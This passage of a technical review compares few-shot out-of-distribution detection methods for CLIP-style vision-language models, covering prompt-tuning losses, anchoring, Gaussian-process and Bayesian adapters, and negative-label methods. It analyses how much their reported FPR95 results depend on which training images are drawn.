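*Average FPR95 in per cent at sixteen shots, scored with GL-MCM. OSPCoOp uses a segmentation model to make artificial OOD images.*

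The ± figures rose in three of the four rows. Each one equals the mean of the spreads on the four OOD collections, which overstates the spread of the average unless the errors on all four collections move together. The spreads on individual collections changed in both directions. For LoCoOp, the loss terms cut the spread on iNaturalist from 2.12 to 0.76 points and raised it on Textures from 0.22 to 3.04.

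The training details list λ₁ = 0.25, λ₂ = 2 and λ₃ = 5, but the best results in the sensitivity tests came at λ₁ = 2, λ₂ = 5 and λ₃ near 0.2. Anyone repeating the experiments should therefore check the settings.

### Adding the same outside images to every training set

All these losses take their negative examples from the team's own photographs. Miao, Pang and colleagues, in *Auxiliary Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, add unlabelled images of other classes. They took these from a collection of 500 classes outside ImageNet-1K, after removing 23 classes that overlapped with the standard OOD collections. Each training batch has 32 of the team's photographs and 64 unlabelled ones.

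LoCoOp's rule cannot find the background in an outside image, because the image has no correct class. Auxiliary Prompt Tuning, or APT, instead compares each region's class probabilities with those of the whole image. The 40% of regions that agree best count as foreground, and the rest as background. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ID}} + 0.6\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{OOD}}(\text{background}) + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{OOD}}(\text{pairs})$$

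where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ID}}$ is the complete loss of an existing method such as SCT, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{OOD}}$ is LoCoOp's negative entropy. Each pair adds the class probabilities of a foreground region to those of a background region from another outside image. Training directly on the foreground regions made detection worse on scene images. Miao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the outside objects, and use pairs to prevent it.

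| Method | 1 shot | 1 shot, with APT | 16 shots | 16 shots, with APT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoOp | 32.79 | 28.02 | 29.47 | 27.19 |
| ID-like | 34.72 | 31.05 | 32.12 | 27.76 |
| SCT | 31.09 | 27.97 | 26.47 | 26.03 |

*Average FPR95 in per cent on the standard test, from* Miao and colleagues.

For LoCoOp and SCT, the gain was larger at one shot, when a team's own photographs include the fewest backgrounds. ID-like showed the opposite pattern. Adding APT to SCT worsened results on Textures at both shot counts, by 2 and 4 points, possibly because the outside images contain few plain surfaces.

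APT helped more on a harder test with 50,000 images from classes similar to ImageNet's. One-shot SCT accepted 94.06% of these OOD images, more than the untuned model with GL-MCM (91.35%), while SCT with APT accepted 89.12%. Some of this gain could arise because the outside images and the test images both come from the larger ImageNet-21K collection.

Training on outside images can make detection worse. Two older methods of training on outliers raised SCT's one-shot FPR95 on the standard test from 31.09% to 36.47% with one and 40.52% with the other.

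If two teams add the same outside images, they share part of their training data, so their detectors should become more similar. This could plausibly reduce the effect of the draw, though each team's own photographs still determine $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ID}}$. Miao and colleagues averaged three runs but did not report how much the results varied, so the prediction remains untested.

### A separate boundary for each class

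Some classes vary more than others, and a single threshold may suit neither the varied nor the uniform ones. Fang, Easwaran and Genest (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-prompt Contrastive Network for Few-shot Out-of-distribution Detection*, therefore estimate a boundary for every class from its own training images. Their method, AMCN, computes a score for each of the k images of class c, takes the mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ of those scores, and sets the boundary at

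$$P_c = a\,\mu_c + (1-a)\,\sigma_c$$

with a fixed mixing weight a. An image that falls outside the boundary of every class is OOD.

AMCN also learns 100 OOD prompts. Half use class names from other datasets, and the other half start from such names and then change them during training. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_1 + 0.4\,\mathcal{L}_2 + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_3 + 0.8\,\mathcal{L}_4$$

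$\mathcal{L}_1$ makes each image match its class prompt better than the OOD prompts and evens out these matches within and between classes. $\mathcal{L}_2$ keeps images closer to the class prompts than to the average OOD prompt, $\mathcal{L}_3$ ties the two kinds of OOD prompt together, and $\mathcal{L}_4$ is meant to widen the gap between class prompts and OOD prompts. However, two of the formulas appear to have sign errors. As printed, $\mathcal{L}_4$ rewards training images for matching the OOD prompts, and the boundary rule excludes images whose class score is too high.

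The boundary depends more directly on the choice of training images than anything in LoCoOp or SCT does, because only a few images determine it. If scores are normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from eight images is typically off by about 27%, and one estimated from two images by about 70%. With one image, the formula for $\sigma_c$ divides zero by zero. Fang and colleagues report one-shot results but don't explain how they set the boundary in that case.

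Replacing a fixed threshold with class-specific boundaries lowered FPR95 on iNaturalist from 20.70% to 18.84% at one shot and from 20.51% to 18.17% at eight. AMCN's reported one-shot average over all four datasets is 30.87%, barely better than SCT's 31.09%. But the four results listed for AMCN average 28.51%, which would put it 2.6 points ahead. Most of that lead comes from Textures, where AMCN's FPR95 is 39.16% and SCT's is 48.87%.

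The eight-shot comparison has a similar problem. Fang and colleagues say they copied the competing results from the original papers, but Yu and colleagues did not test SCT at eight shots. The table lists SCT's average as 32.32%, although the figures given for it average 30.31%. Both are worse than the 27.93% that Yu and colleagues measured with four shots. AMCN's results include no measure of spread, so they do not show how much its boundaries change with different training images.

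## Detectors that rely less on the drawn images

The losses in the previous section change how photographs shape the prompt, but under most of them the photographs still determine nearly everything that training changes. Other methods reduce the photographs' influence. At the extreme, a detector uses no task images, so two teams with the same class list get the same detector.

Less influence should mean less variation between draws, but it also means learning less from the photographs.

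### Holding the prompt near its starting point

A simple model shows what an anchor to the pretrained model should do. Suppose that k photographs suggest a value $\bar x$ for some property of the prompt, with an error of $s/\sqrt{k}$, while the pretrained model suggests $\theta_0$. An anchored method settles on a weighted average:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{k}{k+r}\,\bar x + \frac{r}{k+r}\,\theta_0$$

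Here r is the strength of the anchor, expressed as a number of photographs. The draw then produces a spread of $s\sqrt{k}/(k+r)$.

| Shots | Spread without an anchor | Spread with r = 4 | Weight on the photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 80% |

*Calculated from the formula, with spreads in units of s.*

Anchoring the prompt to its pretrained value with the weight of four photographs removes 80% of the variation at one shot but only 20% at sixteen, and the variation no longer falls steadily as shots increase. At one shot, however, the prompt moves only a fifth of the way from its pretrained value to the value it would take from the photographs alone.

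Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, add an anchor to LoCoOp. For each photograph, their method, GOOD, compares the tuned model's class probabilities $f_i$ with those of untuned CLIP, $f_i^{\text{clip}}$:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-u)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{LoCoOp}} + 0.3\,u\,\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\left|f_i - f_i^{\text{clip}}\right|, \qquad u = \max_i f_i^{\text{clip}}$$

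C is the number of classes and u is the untuned model's confidence. When CLIP already recognises a photograph confidently, the loss mostly keeps the tuned model close to CLIP's prediction. Otherwise, training proceeds much as in LoCoOp.

GOOD should treat wrong labels very differently from SCT, which gives a clear photograph of a heron labelled "tractor" nearly full weight. In GOOD, u does not depend on the label. If GOOD computes u at CLIP's low training temperature, u is 0.99995 for the clear heron, so the wrong label gets a weight of only 0.00005. Clear photographs with correct labels also lose their influence, so training depends mainly on photographs that are difficult for CLIP.

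The paper also proves that the detector's error is at most the sum of a training-loss term, the distance between the tuned and untuned models, and terms that tuning cannot change. This bound does not prove that the anchor helps, because moving closer to CLIP usually raises the training loss, as Li, Cao and colleagues acknowledge. It also does not address differences between draws.

With GL-MCM, GOOD lowered LoCoOp's average FPR95 from 34.57% to 31.22% at one shot, but only from 29.39% to 28.83% at sixteen. The larger gain at one shot fits the simple model. Most of the one-shot gain came from iNaturalist, where FPR95 fell from 28.23% to 15.89%, close to the untuned model's result. The anchor also lowered classification accuracy by about one point at both shot counts.

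On three harder OOD collections, GOOD's AUROC matched the untuned model's to two decimal places. Tuning changed the detector so little there that its performance can hardly depend on the training images. But on Textures, GOOD changed one-shot FPR95 under MCM by eight points, so the two tests may have used different settings. Li, Cao and colleagues averaged three seeds without reporting the spread, so GOOD's smaller dependence on the draw is inferred from its design and has not been measured.

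### Training a copy to beat the original

Lu, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *FA*, use the original prompt as a competitor. FA, short for forced prompt learning, keeps "a photo of a" frozen and trains a copy of it. If $s^f$ and $s^o$ are an image's similarities to the trained and frozen text vectors, the loss for an image of class c is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{e^{s_c^f/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j^f/\tau} + K\sum_j e^{s_j^o/\tau}}, \qquad K = 3$$

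With K = 0, this is CoOp's loss. With K = 3, the trained prompt has to match the photograph better than the frozen prompt and the other classes do. The frozen text vectors also make up three quarters of the terms in the score's denominator.

This loss evens out the influence of the photographs. Both prompts start out identical, so the initial probability of the correct class cannot exceed 1/(1 + K), or 25%. A photograph's influence on its class is proportional to a factor of one minus that probability. In CoOp, this factor is more than a thousand times larger for the foggy heron than for the clear one. In FA, at a temperature of 0.01, it is 0.77 for the foggy heron and 0.75 for the clear one. Labelling the clear heron "tractor" raises its factor to about 1, only a third more than with the correct label. A few difficult or mislabelled photographs should therefore dominate early training much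 less than in CoOp.

The pulls become less equal as the trained prompt improves. At the same temperature, the clear heron's probability rises to 90% once the trained prompt's similarity to it exceeds the frozen prompt's by 0.033. But the paper lists a training temperature of 1, at which the pulls would stay nearly equal throughout.

The one-shot results, from four runs of each method, agree with this reasoning:

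| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 23.30 ± 6.37 | 32.08 ± 3.87 | 39.22 ± 4.55 | 55.78 ± 3.46 | 37.59 ± 0.34 |
| LoCoOp | 21.97 ± 2.91 | 24.95 ± 2.37 | 34.14 ± 2.66 | 49.04 ± 2.77 | 32.53 ± 2.19 |
| SCT | 20.57 ± 10.2 | 24.56 ± 3.03 | 33.27 ± 2.96 | 48.12 ± 2.97 | 31.62 ± 3.19 |
| FA | 14.12 ± 1.32 | 29.99 ± 1.57 | 32.48 ± 1.48 | 34.66 ± 1.21 | 27.81 ± 0.44 |

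*FPR95 in per cent under GL-MCM, with the spread over four runs, from* Lu and colleagues.

FA had the smallest spread on each of the four collections. CoOp's average had an even smaller spread, but only because its large errors on the individual collections cancelled out. FA was also steadier when the same trained models were tested on three harder collections, where its average had a spread of 0.47 points, compared with 1.6 to 3.7 for the other three methods.

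At sixteen shots, FA averaged 25.68% with a spread of 0.58 points, while SCT averaged 27.27% with a spread of 0.44, so FA was no steadier. FA's spread at four shots was 1.09 points. The simple model also predicts a spread that doesn't fall steadily, but four runs are too few to confirm the pattern. In the FoBoR experiments, FA's one-shot spread was only slightly smaller than LoCoOp's.

The paper does not state whether the four runs used different photographs. FA also starts from fixed words, whereas CoOp normally starts from random vectors, and this alone could make its runs more alike. An experiment at sixteen shots helps to separate the two explanations:

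| Frozen prompt | Trained prompt starts from | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | Random vectors | 34.88 ± 2.92 |
| Random vectors | "a photo of a" | 36.03 ± 2.84 |
| "a photo of a" | Random vectors | 26.39 ± 1.02 |
| "a photo of a" | "a photo of a" | 25.68 ± 0.58 |

*From* Lu and colleagues, *under GL-MCM.*

Starting the trained prompt from fixed values made little difference without a meaningful frozen prompt. Adding a meaningful frozen prompt improved the average by more than eight points and cut the spread across runs by about two thirds, even when the trained prompt started from random vectors. This is the best evidence so far that such an anchor makes repeated runs more alike, but it does not separate the effect of the choice of training images from other sources of variation.

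Another of these experiments is relevant to the earlier argument that sharing one context across a thousand classes reduces the effect of which images are drawn. If that argument is right, giving each class its own context should increase the spread across runs. Lu and colleagues measured a spread of 0.55 points with separate contexts and 0.58 with a shared one, although the average was 3.6 points worse with separate contexts. Either sharing a context matters less than the argument suggests, or four runs were too few to detect its effect.

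An anchor does not guarantee steady results when there are few classes. On EuroSAT, which has ten classes, FA under MCM averaged 39.99% with a spread of 7.79 points. At that spread, two teams drawing different training images would get results almost nine points apart on average. CoOp's spread was only 1.03 points, but it accepted 95% of the OOD images, so its results had little room to vary.

### Adding frozen and adapted features together

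MM-Log, the method in *Beyond Raw Similarity*, keeps both versions of the image vector as well as both versions of the text vector. Writing 0 for frozen and a for adapted, its similarity is

$$S = (z_0+z_a)\cdot(t_0+t_a) = S_{00}+S_{0a}+S_{a0}+S_{aa}$$

Training applies the cross-entropy loss to this sum. For detection, MM-Log scores an image by the logarithm of the summed exponentials over all classes, so every class contributes. The idea is that an unfamiliar image may wrongly match the adapted features, but it must also match the frozen ones to score high.

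The frozen term $S_{00}$ does not depend on which training images are drawn. But MM-Log also adapts the image features, which CoOp and FA leave unchanged. Two teams that draw different training images can therefore get different image vectors for the same photograph of a boat, so a new draw can change more in MM-Log than in CoOp.

The paper supports the idea with a bound. If tuning has rotated the image or text vector by an angle δ, the score is at most $4\cos(\delta/2)$. If all four image–text pairs lie within an angle ε, the score is at least $4\cos\varepsilon$. A threshold is therefore guaranteed to separate the two cases when δ is more than twice ε. However, one of the four pairs is the frozen one, and CLIP's similarities are low. At a similarity of 0.30, the angle is 73 degrees, so the guarantee requires a rotation of more than 145 degrees. Ming and Li measured changes of only a few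 degrees, so the bound does little to explain the measured results.

Those results are strong on average. On the standard test, MM-Log's FPR95 was 18.53% with a standard deviation of 4.00 points over three seeds, while FA's was 31.37% with a standard deviation of 1.07. The FA figures match its one-shot results under MCM, but the comparison doesn't include the number of shots for MM-Log. A run two standard deviations worse than MM-Log's average would have an FPR95 of 26.5%, still better than FA's average.

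Testing the terms separately gave a surprising result:

| Terms in the score | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| $S_{00}$ | 42.63 ± 1.23 |
| $S_{aa}$ | 45.88 ± 2.23 |
| $S_{a0}+S_{aa}$ | 41.77 ± 4.23 |
| $S_{0a}+S_{aa}$ | 21.37 ± 2.95 |
| $S_{0a}+S_{aa}+S_{a0}$ | 19.86 ± 3.46 |
| All four | 18.53 ± 4.00 |

*From* Beyond Raw Similarity.

Most of the improvement came from $S_{0a}$, which compares frozen image vectors with adapted text vectors. CoOp already makes that comparison, so it is unclear why the sum performs so much better than CoOp. Adding the remaining frozen terms improved the average but did not reduce the spread.

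The spreads should be treated with caution. The paper lists a spread of 1.23 points for $S_{00}$, even though $S_{00}$ involves no training and its average equals the published zero-shot result. A fixed model tested on fixed images should have no spread.

MM-Log's classification accuracy rose with every increase from 1 to 32 shots, but its out-of-distribution detection was best at 1 and 16 shots. The paper attributes this to a conflict between classification and detection, which the frozen features only partly resolve.

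### Measuring how little a few images show

A detector can also take into account how little evidence it has. *GP-Adapter* does this with Gaussian processes, which return a prediction together with a variance that grows with distance from the data. It fits one process per class to the cached training images, with a target value of 1 for each of them. The similarity between two images at distance d is $e^{-d^2/2\theta^2}$, where θ sets how far an image's influence reaches. Ignoring a tiny noise term and an overall scale, the variance for a test image x is

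$$v(x) = 1 - \mathbf{k}^\top \mathbf{K}^{-1}\mathbf{k}$$

The matrix $\mathbf{K}$ holds the similarities among the cached images, and the vector $\mathbf{k}$ holds their similarities to x. With one cached image and θ = 1, this reduces to $1-e^{-d^2}$.

Suppose typical herons lie near 0 on a line, an unusual heron lies at 2, and a boat lies at 4. Every team has cached a heron at 0, and two teams have one more.

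| Cached herons | Variance for a typical heron at 0.5 | For the unusual heron at 2 | For the boat at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 0 and −1 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

*An invented example, calculated from the formula.*

A second photograph lowers the variance, but its position matters more than having two photographs. The unusual heron looks almost as unfamiliar as the boat for a team with herons at 0 and −1, but not for a team with herons at 0 and 1.

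GP-Adapter's score multiplies the highest class probability by

$$1 + \frac{v_{\max}-v_{\min}}{v_{\max}+v_{\min}}$$

where the maximum and minimum run over the classes. If all other classes have a variance of 1, this factor is 1.29 for the unusual heron with the better-placed pair and 1.01 with the other. The boat gets 1.00 both times.

A new draw of images has a smaller effect in the full method because GP-Adapter combines the image process with a second one built from text prompts. The images get 15% of the weight in the prediction, and the method multiplies their variance by 0.15², or 0.0225, compared with 0.7225 for the text. Raising the images' weight to 20% worsened average FPR95 from 30.23% to 32.09% when GP-Adapter used LoCoOp's prompts.

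With one cached image per class, GP-Adapter cannot learn θ from the data. A single image has a similarity of 1 to itself whatever θ is, so every value fits equally well. GP-Adapter performed about as well as zero-shot MCM with one to four shots and consistently better with eight or more.

| Method, 16 shots | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| CoOp | 37.21 |
| LoCoOp | 33.38 |
| GP-Adapter | 36.04 |
| GP-Adapter with CoOp's prompts | 31.39 |
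| GP-Adapter with LoCoOp's prompts | 30.23 |

*In per cent, averaged over three seeds, from* GP-Adapter.

GP-Adapter alone has no starting vectors or batch order, so differences between seeds should come almost entirely from the cached images. The spread across seeds would therefore isolate the effect of the image draw unusually well, but the paper reports only averages.

Morales-Álvarez, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2024), in *BayesAdapter*, apply a similar idea to a linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors. The classifier has one weight vector per class, and training begins with the class's text vector. Instead of finding a single best set of weights W, BayesAdapter learns a normal distribution q over them by minimising

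$$\mathbb{E}_{q(W)}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\right] + \mathrm{KL}\left(q(W)\,\|\,p(W)\right)$$

The second term measures how far q has moved from a prior p centred on the text vectors, and penalising this distance keeps q close to p. To classify an image, the method samples several sets of weights and averages their class probabilities. If the samples give different predictions, the average is less confident.

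The anchored average at the start of this section is the simplest such model. Its Bayesian variance, $s^2/(k+r)$, depends on the number of photographs but not on their positions. BayesAdapter also learns only one variance per class, so its uncertainty about a class is the same in every direction.

Across eleven datasets and 1 to 32 shots, BayesAdapter could classify 21.9% of test images at 99% confidence while being as accurate as that confidence implies, compared with 12.5% for CLAP, the version with a single set of weights. Its overall accuracy was about half a percentage point lower than CLAP's. Morales-Álvarez and colleagues note that it performs poorly with very few shots because it has more to estimate. The experiments measured confidence on images of the listed classes, so they don't show how well BayesAdapter rejects images of other classes, such as boats, or how much its weights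 change with a new draw of training images.

### Finding or generating the training images

LAPT (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) needs only the class names as input. It automatically retrieves or generates images for each name, then tunes prompts on them, with separate trainable tokens for ID and OOD classes. Miyai and colleagues still classify it as few-shot in their survey because it trains on ID images, even though nobody has to label them.

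Two teams that use the same retriever with the same settings get the same photographs, so the draw no longer causes differences between their detectors. A generator run with different seeds gives them different images, but they can make as many as they like. Going from 16 to 1,024 images per class would cut the error in the average background by a factor of eight.

LAPT mostly shifts the dependence on images rather than removing it. The average background still has an influence, but it now depends on the retriever or generator. Errors can also become systematic. ImageNet has separate classes for the bird and the machine called "crane", and a search for "crane" could mix them up in the same way for every team.

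Its average FPR95 on the standard test is 23.40%, according to *Beyond Raw Similarity*. The "± 0.00" beside that figure should not be read as a measured spread, because the paper's comparison adds it to every result copied from another paper.

### Using words in place of images

*Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces NegLabel, a method that uses no task images. NegLabel takes words from the dictionary WordNet and keeps those least similar to the task's class names. CLIP then compares each test image with both the class names and the kept words. The boat on the lake may match "heron" a little, but it should match "rowboat" better, so it gets a low score.

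NegLabel's average FPR95 is 25.40%, and no draw of training images can change it. The choice of words takes over that role.

Chen, Gao and Xu (2024), in *Conjugated Semantic Pool Improves OOD Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, analysed this choice. Suppose an ID image matches each of m negative words with average probability $q_1$, and an OOD image with a higher probability $q_2$. If the matches are independent, the number of matching words is roughly normal. With a threshold that accepts half of the ID images, and equal probabilities for all words, the share of OOD images that also pass is

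$$\text{FPR50} = \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{m}\,(q_1-q_2)}{\sqrt{q_2(1-q_2)}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 1,000 words, $q_1$ = 0.10 and $q_2$ = 0.12, this is 2.6%. More words help only while the gap lasts. If another 3,000 words lie closer to the task's classes and raise $q_1$ to 0.115, FPR50 climbs to 16.5%. Larger dictionaries also bring in synonyms, whose matches are not independent, and obscure words that hardly any image matches.

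Chen and colleagues therefore created new labels by combining adjectives with broad nouns, such as "white creature" or "valuable item". Adding these to the dictionary words lowered average FPR95 to 17.51%. On Textures, FPR95 fell from NegLabel's 43.56% to 25.52%. Some of the broad nouns, including "landscape", "scene" and "pattern", describe the standard OOD collections fairly well, which may exaggerate the improvement. However, they report that many other sets of nouns also gave large improvements.

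The method also did well on a test similar to the heron problem, with the birds of Waterbirds as ID and background scenes as OOD. Its FPR95 was 12.07%, compared with 29.16% for NegLabel and 33.62% for MCM.

The 17.51% is an average over ten seeds, which cannot measure the effect of which images are drawn because the method uses no training images. In a separate test of the method's components, the complete version scored 17.71%, which suggests that other sources of variation have little effect.

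*Activation Matters*, a newer method, reintroduces a dependence on images at test time. It selects negative labels according to how strongly incoming test images activate them. Two teams with identical class lists could then end up with different detectors if their test images differ.

### When labelled images are worth the variation

On the standard test, detectors without task images set a high bar:

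| Detector | What a new draw can change | Average FPR95 | Reported spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugated Semantic Pool | Nothing | 17.51 | – |
| NegLabel | Nothing | 25.40 | – |
| LAPT | Nothing, if the image source is fixed | 23.40 | – |
| GP-Adapter, 16 shots | The image cache, with 15% of the weight | 36.04 | – |
| GOOD, 16 shots | The prompt, held near CLIP | 28.83 | – |
| FA, 16 shots | The trained copy of the prompt | 25.68 | 0.58 |
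| MM-Log | The prompt and the image features | 18.53 | 4.00 |

*FPR95 in per cent, as published. A dash means that the figures used here come without a spread.*

If using labelled images improves the average by g points, and the tuned detector's results are normally distributed with standard deviation s, a single run does worse than the fixed detector with probability $\Phi(-g/s)$. That probability is 16% when the gain equals the standard deviation and about 2% when the gain is twice the standard deviation. One run of MM-Log would do worse than NegLabel about 4% of the time. One run of sixteen-shot FA would do worse about two times in three, because its average is no better.

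MM-Log is the newest of these detectors, and *Beyond Raw Similarity* presents its average as the best on this test. The comparison leaves out the Conjugated Semantic Pool, whose average from two years earlier is one point better. If the published figures are accurate, a single training run of MM-Log would beat that average about 40% of the time.

A detector can also use labelled images and negative words together. Yu and colleagues lowered NegLabel's average FPR95 from 25.40% to 22.34% by combining it with sixteen-shot SCT. If the combination varied as much as SCT did in the reruns, by about 1.5 points, roughly one draw of training images in fifty would make it worse than NegLabel alone. Its average FPR95 is still almost five points higher than the Conjugated Semantic Pool's.

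The case for labelling is stronger when the OOD images closely resemble the task's classes. *Beyond Raw Similarity* used a hundred ImageNet classes as ID and ten others as OOD. NegLabel accepted 40.20% of the OOD images, compared with 33.76% for FA and 22.55% for MM-Log, but LoCoOp accepted 61.40%. The choice of method therefore matters at least as much as the decision to label.

Labelling images also improved detection on the usual OOD datasets when there were fewer classes. With 100 ImageNet classes, *GP-Adapter* reports an average FPR95 of 15.94% for sixteen-shot LoCoOp, compared with 32.58% for zero-shot MCM. That gain is many times larger than LoCoOp's usual spread, though the experiments did not include NegLabel, which might have closed much of the gap.

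A team that needs labelled images for accuracy can classify with the tuned text vectors and compute the OOD score with the original ones, so that detection does not depend on those images. This requires storing a second set of vectors. On the wildlife-camera test of Noda and colleagues, this approach would have combined LoCoOp's higher accuracy with the untuned model's better AUROC.
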